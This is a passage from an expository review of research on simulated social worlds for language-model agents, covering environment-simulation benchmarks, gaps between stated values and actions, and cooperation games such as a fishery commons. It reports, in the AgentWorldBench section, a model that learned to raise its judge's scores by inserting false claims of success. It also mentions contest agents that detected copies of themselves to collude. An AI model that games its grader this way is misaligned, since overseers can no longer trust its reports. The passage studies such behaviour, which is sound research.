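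The timing of actions also varies. Concordia can run agents in turn, as in a conversation, or all in the same step, as when traders submit orders to a market. It can also let them act at any time, as on social media. If Mara and another customer both want the last lantern, whoever goes first gets it when they take turns, but if they act simultaneously, the simulation needs a rule to resolve the conflict. In an evaluation, a model whose agents always move first may look greedier than it is. The 2023 version avoided a fixed advantage by putting agents in random order. It could also process their turns in parallel to save time, but Vezhnevets and colleagues warned that this often made the simulated world inconsistent.

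### Forbidding an action and preventing it

A designer who wants to stop Mara overspending can put a rule in her prompt or the Game Master's prompt, or add a check to the code. A rule in a prompt only changes how likely a model is to write that she overspends, while a check in the code prevents the purchase whatever the model writes, provided the action passes through the check.

Whether to forbid an action in the prompt or block it in the code depends on what the researchers want to measure. To find out whether an agent steals, they have to forbid theft in the prompt and leave it possible in the code. Emergence World and Huyut's simulated bank both left forbidden actions possible. If the code had blocked all thefts, the count of completed thefts would have been zero for every model, even those that tried to steal. Researchers could still have learned from the attempts, but only if the log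 recorded them.

If an agent can create coins by mentioning them, its wealth at the end of the run measures little more than what it claimed. The world may therefore need a coded limit on creating money, even if a written rule against stealing it is enough.

A rule in the Game Master's prompt is a poor substitute for either, because whether a theft succeeds would then depend on the Game Master's model as well as the agent's. If researchers replaced both models together, they could not tell whether a change in the number of thefts came from the agents or the Game Master. Keeping the Game Master's model fixed while changing the agents' avoids this problem, although the Game Master can still make mistakes.

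### How accurately models simulate environments

Three evaluations published between May and October 2026 tested how closely language models can imitate environments that researchers could also run. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests a single step in each of its 400 cases, which are drawn from 167 small software environments. Each case gives a model the complete current state, an action, and the code that carries out the action. The model has to predict the message the agent will receive and every change to the state. Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with the result of running the code.

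When the action should have left the state unchanged, all seven models were right at least 99% of the time. When it should have changed something, they produced the correct new state in only 10% to 23% of cases. Five of the models still predicted the agent's message correctly in 64% to 82% of these cases, while the other two often gave the message in the wrong format. An agent could therefore read that its action had succeeded when the new state was wrong, and neither the agent nor a researcher reading the messages would notice.

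Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven models for some of these groups.

| Changes the action should make | Cases with the correct new state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

Accuracy falls steeply as the number of changes increases, though not at every step. Liu and colleagues attribute a similar rise at seven changes in the original test to actions that repeat one simple change many times. In Mara's shop, even a successful purchase changes at least four things, because the coins and the lantern each leave one person and reach another.

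In some of the errors, the models invented rules or content. One action recorded three wildlife sightings, and the code accepted all of them. Three models wrongly treated latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid and rejected the sightings. A fourth rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, though they were more than eleven days apart. The code in the models' prompts contained neither rule. Another action requested an analysis of Toyota's shares, and DeepSeek-V3.2 added a complete analysis of Sony's. Generated worlds can thus reject valid actions or provide more than an action requested, even when the prompt contains the exact rules.

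The scores understate how often a simulated response would be good enough, because the new state had to match exactly. Some values, such as the time at which a task was completed, come from the computer's clock when the code runs. A model cannot predict these from its prompt, and few social simulations would depend on them. Even when the models reasoned before answering, they got only 19% to 25% of the state-changing cases right. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task slightly outperformed all seven overall, but it too was nearly always wrong on cases with five or more changes.

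AgentWorldBench, the test in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, scores such details less strictly. It contains 2,170 moments from real sessions in which AI agents used command lines, search engines, phones and other software. A model is given the session so far and the agent's next action, and predicts what the software will return. GPT-5.2, as judge, compares the prediction with the real response and scores it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The judge requires an exact match for, say, the contents of a file the agent has written, but accepts any plausible value for a timestamp.

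Even so, the best average score was 58.71 out of 100, achieved by the Qwen Team's own model, which they had trained on more than ten million recorded interactions. GPT-5.4 scored 58.25. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities. Web search was the hardest domain, probably because a model cannot deduce what a search engine will find, and no model scored above 38 in it.

These scores are marks given by a judge, not percentages of correct predictions, and they depend on which judge is used. When the team tried two other judges, all three ranked the models in nearly the same order, but GPT-5.2 gave the lowest marks. During training, the team's model also learned to raise its marks without simulating more accurately, by inserting claims into its simulated responses that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct. The team countered this partly by having ordinary code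 check some of the predictions.

Single-step scores do not measure what happens when an agent acts on a series of wrong responses. Long and colleagues tested this with ALFWorld and SciWorld, a text game about science experiments. An agent attempted each task first in the real game and then in a simulation written by a language model. The researchers took the actions from the simulated attempt and replayed them in the real game.

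One study compared two simulators: a language model with an ordinary prompt and a hybrid called Trace2Env. Trace2Env first extracts the game's commands, rules and typical responses from recordings of real play. During the simulation, a model consults this material and proposes a response along with any changes to the state. Ordinary code then tests the changes on a copy of the state before making them permanent.

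| Game | Simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Ordinary prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | Ordinary prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

With the ordinary prompt, the agent succeeded more often in the simulation than in the real game, but in ALFWorld almost none of those successful runs succeeded when replayed. In one case, the agent tried to "put" a box of tissues somewhere. The ordinary simulator reported that the box was in place, and the agent went on to complete a task it would have failed in the real game. Trace2Env correctly responded that nothing had happened, and the agent then checked what it was carrying, asked for help, and found the "move" command.

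This result does not show that the coded checks caused the difference, because the ordinary simulator also had no recordings to learn the game's vocabulary from, and a single wrong command can spoil an entire replay. Long and colleagues tested the checks and the recorded knowledge separately on single steps in seven other environments. With GPT-5.6 Sol writing the responses, the ordinary prompt scored 69.5 out of 100. Adding only the state tracking and checks raised this to 70.8, adding only the recorded knowledge raised it to 74.4, and the full system scored 75.9. Most of the improvement in single steps therefore came from better information about the environment. The checks may matter more over a long run, when the simulator has to keep its responses consistent, but the replay test did not examine them separately.

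With Trace2Env, the agent succeeded on 35 of 40 SciWorld tasks in the simulation but on 24 in the replay. An evaluator who saw only the simulated results would have overestimated how well the agent's actions worked.

All three evaluations rely on software that can supply the right answer. Liu and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to environments with unwritten rules or without code to run, and Li and colleagues consider the fidelity of simulated environments under-researched. Much of what happens in a simulated society follows unwritten rules or cannot be checked by running code. Researchers can replay a game to check whether "put" works, but they have no such check for whether the shop's owner would forgive the assistant. A score based on the owner's forgiveness therefore depends partly on the model that writes the owner's reply.

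## Where what models say and what they do come apart

A simulated shop takes effort to build, and its Game Master can make mistakes about what is in the till. It is much easier to ask a language model whether a shop assistant who is behind on the rent may take the owner's money. If the answer reliably predicted what the model would do when playing the shop assistant, the simulation would be unnecessary.

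Economists face a similar problem when they study people. A stated preference is what someone reports wanting or valuing, for example in a survey, while a revealed preference is what an observer infers from that person's choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) explain in *Alignment Revisited* that economists separate the two because they often differ. People tend to answer surveys with ideals, intentions and socially acceptable responses, while their choices involve constraints and trade-offs. A shopper who praises fair-trade coffee in a survey may still buy a cheaper brand.

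In research on language models, a stated preference is usually the model's answer to a general question about values, and a revealed preference is the option it picks in a concrete situation. Both are meant to measure propensity, not capability. Revealed preferences still have to be inferred, because the same behaviour can have different motives. A shop assistant who doesn't steal may be honest, or may believe that the owner is watching.

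### A value and a workplace

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Clark and Mitra used 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, such as honesty, wealth and creativity. They combined each value with 12 countries and 11 topics, including work, religion and health, to make 7,392 items. For each item, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it. The researchers then tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

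One item concerns "social power" at work in India.

1. The abstract question tells the model to suppose that it is from India and asks how strongly it agrees or disagrees, in the context of work, with social power, defined as control over others and dominance.
2. The model disagrees.
3. In a separate query, the model chooses between two actions. The one that expresses social power is to make decisions for the team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to the deadlines one has set.
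4. The model chooses that action.

Shen and colleagues put each question in eight wordings, averaged the answers, and converted each average to 0 for agreement or 1 for disagreement. This item therefore scores 1 for the stated value and 0 for the action, a mismatch. They also measured the distance between the two averages before conversion, so that a small gap between value and action counts for less than a large one.

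Between 14% and 19% of each model's items were mismatches. The study's main measure, the F1 score, makes the gap look much larger. It is 1 when answers and actions match perfectly, but GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo only 0.18. The formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b + m}$$

where $m$ is the number of mismatches and $b$ is the number of items on which the model rejected the value both times. Items on which it endorsed the value both times do not count at all, although they are the great majority.

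It makes sense to leave them out because models endorse most of Schwartz's values, so a model that always chose the value-expressing action would match most of its stated answers by default. The published figures imply that GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value in about 1,540 items but chose the rejecting action in only about 155 of them, or a tenth. For GPT-4o-mini, the share was about half. These estimates are rough, but they show that a model can have a high overall match rate even when the values it rejects only weakly predict the actions it avoids.

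The Indian example also shows a weakness of the method. A manager who delegates tasks and enforces deadlines has power over other people, but few would call this dominance. A model could reject dominance and approve of ordinary management without contradicting itself. Shen and colleagues had people from nine of the countries check a sample of 90 actions, and the majority judged that 88% of them expressed or rejected the value correctly. The other 12% is not far below the mismatch rates, so poorly matched actions could account for some of the gap. The model was also told to suppose it was from India, so its answers may reflect how it portrays Indian workers.

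### One principle in several situations

Gu and colleagues compared models' answers to general questions about principles with their choices in concrete scenarios altered one detail at a time. They wrote 23 general questions, with ten paraphrases of each, and 124 scenarios. Nearly all had only two permitted answers. A model's stated preference for a principle is the share of a question's 11 wordings (the original and its paraphrases) in which it chose that principle, and its revealed preference is the share of scenarios in which it chose the matching option. In their worked example, a model chooses a principle in 9 of 11 wordings (0.82) but the matching option in only 5 of 10 scenarios (0.50), a deviation of 0.32.

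The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, which called for a choice. They also calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, which was 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini. They interpret GPT-4.1's higher value as a deeper change in its internal reasoning, but they calculated both measures from the same counts of answers, which contain no information about internal reasoning.

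In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed in 10 of 11 wordings that employees should be paid according to their contribution. It then had to choose why a colleague in a scenario, who contributes 5% less than others, insists on equal bonuses, and it chose his wish to maximise his pay. When the scenario said "you" instead of "your colleague", it chose the more flattering reason, that performance is hard to measure.

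Gu and colleagues count the second answer as a departure from the principle of pay by contribution. But the question in the scenario is why someone wants equal bonuses, and a person can answer that without taking a view on whether bonuses should be equal. The contrast between the two versions is more convincing, because the answer became more charitable when only the role changed.

Another pair of scenarios changed the gender of a character choosing a partner. As "Peter", GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive candidate, but as "Kate", with the same looks and income, it chose the one who earned more. Its explanation of Kate's choice mentioned stability and compatibility but not gender, so an evaluator relying on it would have missed that gender changed the choice.

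These examples suggest three possible explanations for a mismatch:

- The model does not apply in a particular case what it endorses in general.
- The question and the scenario measure different things, as with dominance and deadlines.
- The format forces the model to choose when it has no settled preference, and researchers then treat an arbitrary answer as a preference.

A mismatch is a failure to act on a stated value only if the other two explanations can be ruled out.

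### Allowing a model not to choose

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much the forced choice matters. They gave 24 models comparisons between 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions favour different values. They ranked each model's values from 1 to 16 based on each set of answers, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

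In some conditions, a model had to choose one of two options. In others, it could also answer that it had no preference or that the choice depended on the circumstances. Mahajan and colleagues excluded these neutral answers from the rankings.

| General comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
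| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Rose markedly across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The dilemmas and the model stayed the same, so the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is strong evidence that forced choices can exaggerate the gap between what a model says and what it does. When the model had to answer every general comparison, its weak or arbitrary preferences affected the ranking as much as its firm ones.

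However, the higher correlation is based on fewer comparisons. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers to the general questions were neutral. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that was neutral on 90% of them would leave only 12 comparisons for ranking all 16 values. The result suggests that a model's firm preferences predict its choices fairly well, but it provides little evidence about the many cases where the model has none.

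The near-zero correlations in the last row do not show that models act against their values either. Many models gave mostly neutral answers to the dilemmas, which left too few choices to produce a reliable ranking. Some versions of Mistral's 8B model were neutral in almost every dilemma.

If a model answers "it depends", the dilemma is removed from the ranking. In a simulation, the model playing the shop assistant does not have to decide whether to steal, because it can wait, ask the owner for an advance or leave the shop. But the rent is still due and waiting has consequences too, so the evaluator can observe what the circumstances lead the model to do.

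Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding each model's own ranking of values to its instructions before the dilemmas. A few models became more consistent, but many became less consistent, including all the Claude models. The lack of a reminder is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The length of the list may be part of the problem, since earlier research they cite found that reminders helped much more with three values than with six.

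### Questions that fit the behaviour

Psychologists have long known that broad personality tests predict specific acts poorly, even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared two kinds of questionnaire in 11 models. One measured the Big Five personality traits, with items such as whether the model sees itself as cautious. The other, based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, measured attitudes and intentions towards a particular act, such as turning over cards carefully in a specific game.

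The models then did four tasks that measured risk-taking in a card game, giving in to social pressure (sycophancy), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. For each model, the researchers varied the sampling settings and instructions and tested whether changes in its answers correlated with changes in its behaviour.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, excluding implicit bias. This is within the range of correlations between human intentions and actions. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour on the same tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07. Some of the gap between what models said and did in earlier studies may therefore come from asking questions that were too general.

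For some tasks, the advantage depended on the model having its questionnaire answers in view.

| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The negative correlation for implicit bias means that stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped responses. The sycophancy result has a different cause. The models answered the questionnaire similarly in both conditions, but their behaviour in one condition was unrelated to their behaviour in the other, so answering the questions had evidently changed how they behaved afterwards. An evaluator who asks a model about theft and then starts the shop simulation in the same conversation could therefore be measuring the effect of the question.

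Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, showed a clearly positive correlation overall between what they said and what they did when the conversations were separate. Adding personas made the models' self-descriptions more consistent but did not restore the correlation for any of the other nine. Nearly every agent in a simulation has a persona, so an agent's consistent answers in an interview are weak evidence that it will act accordingly.

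Another possibility is that human questionnaires do not suit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about habits that models have, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers, and compared 25 models' answers with 151 people's ratings of 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The average correlation was only 0.09, although it was 0.40 for wordiness. For responsiveness, the self-reports agreed more closely with ratings by other language models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18), so a language model's ratings may be a poor check on another model's self-description.

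Questionnaires about harmful attitudes have similar problems. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that scores for sexism, racism and morality correlated weakly or even negatively with measures of model behaviour. Reversing the order of the answer options also changed the scores, which casts doubt on whether they measure a stable attitude.

Both people and language models show a gap between the values they declare and the choices they make. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the two groups on a values questionnaire and a set of everyday scenarios, and found only limited agreement between the two measures in both groups. Judging a model's consistency fairly therefore requires human results on the same tasks, because perfect consistency is an unreasonable standard.

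### Reporting a wall and walking into it

Most of the "revealed" choices in this literature are still answers to a single prompt. When a model selects an action from Shen and colleagues' list, no team has to meet the deadline and no colleague objects. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) similarly criticises earlier research because many tests of behaviour are structured much like questionnaires. Researchers observe actions that change an environment only in studies of agents.

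*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a maze drawn in text on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, it saw the whole grid, produced reasoning and moved in one of four directions. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

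The beliefs in this study are about the state of the maze, not moral values, so the question and the action can concern exactly the same wall. This makes the comparison less ambiguous than one between dominance and deadlines. In three cases, the agent tried to move into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. The researchers chose these cases because the agent had failed, so the cases show that such failures happen but not how often. The separate question may also have prompted the model to work out something it had not used when choosing the move.

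To measure the gap more broadly, Okcu and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate the agent's position and whether it had the key from the model's internal activations. They also inferred from the agent's moves how much it valued each possible state. In their notation, $s$ is the current state, $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows from action $a$, and $g$ is the inferred value of a state. The belief-action gap is

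$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}[g(T(s,a))].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over possible states, weighted by the probabilities that the probes assign to them. The formula subtracts the value of the chosen action from the value of the best available one. A gap of zero means the agent did as well as it could, given its estimated beliefs and values.

The average gap between the model's beliefs and actions fell from 0.47 when it had to act immediately to 0.27 when it reasoned first. But in states the probes had not seen in training, their accuracy in identifying the agent's exact position fell from 35% before reasoning to 13% afterwards. The smaller gap therefore does not seem to have come from a more precise representation of the maze. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the researchers' estimate of what the agent valued predicted only 45% of its moves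 after reasoning. Some apparent failures to act on a belief may be errors in that estimate.

The researchers then replaced the start of the model's reasoning with text from a different decision. The model gave the action from that other decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for its original action. In another test, they added one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice when the probability of its eventual action had been below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases.

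Editing the activations had much less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random pattern of the same strength did. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens (short pieces of text) of the reasoning with those from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues caution that other edits might have worked better, so the result does not prove that the model makes no use of this information.

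The maze study is more direct evidence than the studies of stated values that a model can fail to use information it has. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes related preliminary experiments in which agents that kept going in circles still had fairly precise internal representations of their situation. Neither study shows that the same thing happens with moral values. The sentence that changed the agent's choice named a specific move, whereas Mahajan and colleagues' reminders listed general values and often did not help. Perhaps a principle affects an action mainly when the model's reasoning turns it into a conclusion about the case at hand, but testing this would require an experiment that varies the principle and the conclusion separately.

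### Predictions over several steps

An agent's environment can also influence its decisions in ways that a questionnaire leaves out. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operated websites for users with particular values and preferences. Telling the agents about these values and preferences changed their decisions, but so did whatever the page made most prominent. The study therefore measures how well an agent carries out someone else's priorities. Even so, a model's answer about which product best suits a user may not predict what its agent buys from a page that promotes another one.

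*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a more worrying version of the problem, in which models do well on benchmarks of moral dilemmas but behave destructively when acting as agents with conflicting goals. The dilemmas and the agents' tasks may differ in many ways, so this contrast alone does not show which of the three explanations applies.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could predict their own agents' behaviour over several rounds of a game. In each round, a player receives ten dollars and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenters triple this sum, and the partner decides how much to return. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, all now old models, played characters with detailed personas.

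Each model forecast how much its character would send, and the researchers compared these forecasts with the character's actual play. For most combinations of model and partner, the average error grew as the forecasts extended from one round to six. With the two more generous partners, however, Llama 3.1 8B's error stayed level or fell slightly. Asking about the next action may therefore usually be more useful than asking about one several steps later.

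The researchers also asked each model how traits such as age or openness would affect the amounts people send, and compared the answers with the behaviour of 50 characters in a single round. They then included each model's answers in its prompt. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.50 to 0.80, but for Gemma 2 27B it fell from 0.40 to about zero. As with Mahajan and colleagues' reminders, repeating a model's stated views to it does not reliably make it act on them.

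Mannekote and colleagues asked the model to forecast specific sums, which should be easier to match to behaviour than scores on a general questionnaire. Their six-round game also removed much of the uncertainty of a social world. Each partner returned a fixed sum of one, three or five dollars whenever it had enough money, and the model had this information when it made its forecast.

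## What changes when other agents are present

The partners in Mannekote and colleagues' game followed a fixed rule and never retaliated, but most partners do react. If one shop assistant pockets all the tips tonight, a colleague may do the same tomorrow. An agent's result therefore depends on its partners' policies (their rules for choosing actions) as well as its own.

Suppose two assistants empty a tip jar every evening, and each can either share or grab. If both share, they get £3 each. If only one grabs, the grabber gets £5 and the other gets nothing. If both grab, customers notice the quarrel and tip less, so they get £1 each. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. On any one evening, each assistant earns more by grabbing, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both grab than if they both share.

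The table shows what an assistant with each policy earns over ten evenings. A copier shares on the first evening and then repeats the partner's last choice.

| Assistant's policy | Partner always shares | Partner is a copier | Partner always grabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | £30 | £30 | £0 |
| Always grab | £50 | £14 | £10 |
| Copy | £30 | £30 | £9 |

Always sharing works well with cooperative partners but earns nothing from an exploiter. An evaluator can change which policy ranks first by changing the mix of partners. When copiers, partners who always share and partners who always grab are equally common, grabbing earns the most on average, about £25. When three partners in five are copiers, one always shares and one always grabs, copying earns the most, about £26, and grabbing falls to £20.

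Evaluators can make sure that every model meets the same partners. To do this, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes partners that follow fixed rules. But a model can do well against such partners and still adapt poorly when a partner changes strategy. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies and did at least as well as the best of them, such as copying the partner's last move. When a partner's strategy changed mid-game, the models adapted less well than people did.

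### The contest's protocol

Smith and colleagues made the choice of partners part of the test itself. Their contest, which compared scaffolds built with Concordia, separates the substrate from the background population, as Melting Pot did. Smith and colleagues define a substrate as a partially observable stochastic game without rewards:

$$E = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{A}, p \rangle$$

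Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world, $\mathcal{O}$ is what the agents can observe and $\mathcal{A}$ is what they can do. Given the current state and every agent's action, the function $p$ gives the probability of each next state and set of observations. The game is partially observable because an agent sees only its own observations. It has no rewards because the substrate determines what happens when, for example, workers strike, but not how good that outcome is. The researchers define success separately.

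A scenario adds partners to the substrate:

$$G = \langle E, \rho, m \rangle$$

The background strategy $\rho$ might be naive altruism, stubbornness, or cooperation only when others cooperate. The mode $m$ sets the proportions of focal and background agents. Copies of the focal agent form the majority in resident mode, while in visitor mode the focal agent is in the minority.

Resident mode tests whether a way of cooperating can last. It should remain stable when the background agents are cooperative and resist them when they are not. Four assistants who always share would do well together, but a newcomer who always grabs could take £50 from each of them over ten evenings. Visitor mode tests whether an agent can recognise and adopt the customs of a group it has just joined. A grabber who joined a group of copiers would earn £14 from each of them, but would earn £30 from each by sharing.

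Most partners in resident mode are copies of the focal agent, so an agent could gain by recognising them. Two teams tried something like this. One gave its agent a way to detect copies, and the other's agent switched strategies depending on whether it seemed to be among potential colluders. These agents came 20th and 23rd out of 26, counting a baseline agent.

The protocol scores the focal agent by the share of agents in the group that play jointly cooperative strategies. If four out of five workers joined a strike, for instance, the score might be 0.8. This avoids comparing how much different agents value the same outcome.

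In the contest, however, a language model scored each agent on the outcome of the scenario, and the organisers ranked agents by these individual returns. They relied on the design of the scenarios to reward cooperation. An agent could still raise its score by exploiting its partners' mistakes, without cooperating more, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the test scenarios offered such opportunities.

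### The contest's results

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final scaffold. Every scaffold ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, with a limit on calls to the model at each step. The organisers used five substrates.

| Substrate | What the agents do | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Friends agree on a pub, which may turn out to be closed | Each has a favourite |
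| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Holding out for a better price can lose the deal |
| State formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | They also have to satisfy their own villagers |
| Labour collective action | Workers choose between striking and working | A worker can keep earning while others strike |
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | A contestant can break a promise to cooperate |

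Teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested them on 14 held-out scenarios, which varied the time, place and number of players and introduced unfamiliar partners. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest theoretically possible score and 1 is the highest. Scores measured the agents' returns, not how often they cooperated. In one scenario, the average was nearly 0.9. Only five agents performed clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

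The organisers ranked the agents by Elo, a rating system from chess that estimates strength from wins and losses. The top five and the baseline then played one another in a cross-play round.

| Agent | How its team described it | Rank on held-out scenarios | Rank in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | Looks for common ground but keeps its own profit in view | 4 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | Builds a model of the world and the other agents, then reasons from it | 2 | 2 |
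| hgyun_loss_aversion | Chooses the action with the smallest expected loss | 5 | 3 |
| super_agent | Considers the others' mental states and avoids risk | 3 | 4 |
| Rational agent | Baseline | 16 | 5 |
| MegaMind | Picks an "expert" personality to counter its opponents | 1 | 6 |

MegaMind fell from first place to last when its partners were other strong entries. Three alternative ranking methods placed it fourth in cross-play, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but all of them agreed on the top three. A scaffold for countering opponents may have worked better on the organisers' background agents than on other finalists, but the contest didn't test this explanation.

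Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, coordination, negotiation, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their estimated skill at persuasion. The reported weakness in norm enforcement is based on the lowest-scoring agents, which were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

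These skill labels overlap heavily with the substrates. In the published descriptions, every substrate except haggling requires persuasion, so the effect of persuasion is hard to separate from anything else that makes haggling easier. Only the reality show requires following conventions, and only the pub requires coordination. The results are therefore better evidence of which situations are difficult than of which skills are missing.

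Gemma also sometimes produced irrelevant text, and entrants reported that some agents' actions did not match what they had just said. Several agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, perhaps because their teams had fitted them too closely to the public set. Because every agent used the same small model, the contest provides little evidence of how well current models cooperate.

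### A lake that can run out of fish

In a shared fishery, cooperation means leaving enough fish for next month. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of whether groups of language-model agents can do this. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch. The simulation then carries out all the catches at once and reveals them, and the agents talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If less than five tons are left, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

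The largest total catch that leaves the stock no smaller next month is

$$f(t) = \max\{x \mid g\,(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\}$$

where $h(t)$ is the amount of fish at the start of month $t$ and $g$ is the growth factor, which is 2. For a full lake, $f(t)$ is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. If every agent tries to take 12, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and they empty the lake in the third month. Each ends up with about 32 tons, compared with 120 from a year of restraint. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to limit the group's catch, but it cannot do so alone.

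GovSim has two other versions with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. Across all three versions, GPT-4o preserved the resource for 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most models never succeeded and usually exhausted the resource in the first month.

Talking helped the agents limit overuse, which rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four most successful models. In these discussions, the agents almost always shared information or negotiated, and only about 1% of what they said was an excuse or a punishment. But cooperation was fragile. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

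The researchers also prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, an idea philosophers call universalization. Runs lasted four months longer on average. The added sentence warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than $f(t)$ and gave the value of $f(t)$. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from agents not having to calculate that value, rather than from moral reasoning.

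Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery test with three runs per model. The models from the original study succeeded or failed as they had before. Among models new to the test, DeepSeek-V3 took almost exactly the sustainable maximum for all 12 months, while GPT-4o-mini destroyed the fishery in the first month. The researchers then ran these two models together.

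| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | All | 12.0 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | All | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | One in three | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.3 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 |

GPT-4o-mini would look perfectly sustainable in a visitor test with four DeepSeek partners, and completely unsustainable in a resident test. In one exchange, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons in the first month agreed to a DeepSeek agent's proposed limit of 10 tons each. But the agents choose their first catch before they can talk, so when GPT-4o-mini was in the majority, the lake collapsed before any agent could persuade the others to catch less.

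Groups made up mostly of good partners could still fail early. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, while groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents always lasted 12. A model's success among its own copies may therefore be a poor guide to how it copes with one careless partner. In longer simulations with several models, an agent may also change how closely it follows rules, which is known as normative drift.

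The problem persists in newer models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needs seven fish per round and must leave the group permanently if its catch and savings cannot cover them. When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of runs reached the twelfth round without anyone starving. This figure is not comparable with GovSim's survival rate because of the added need for food.

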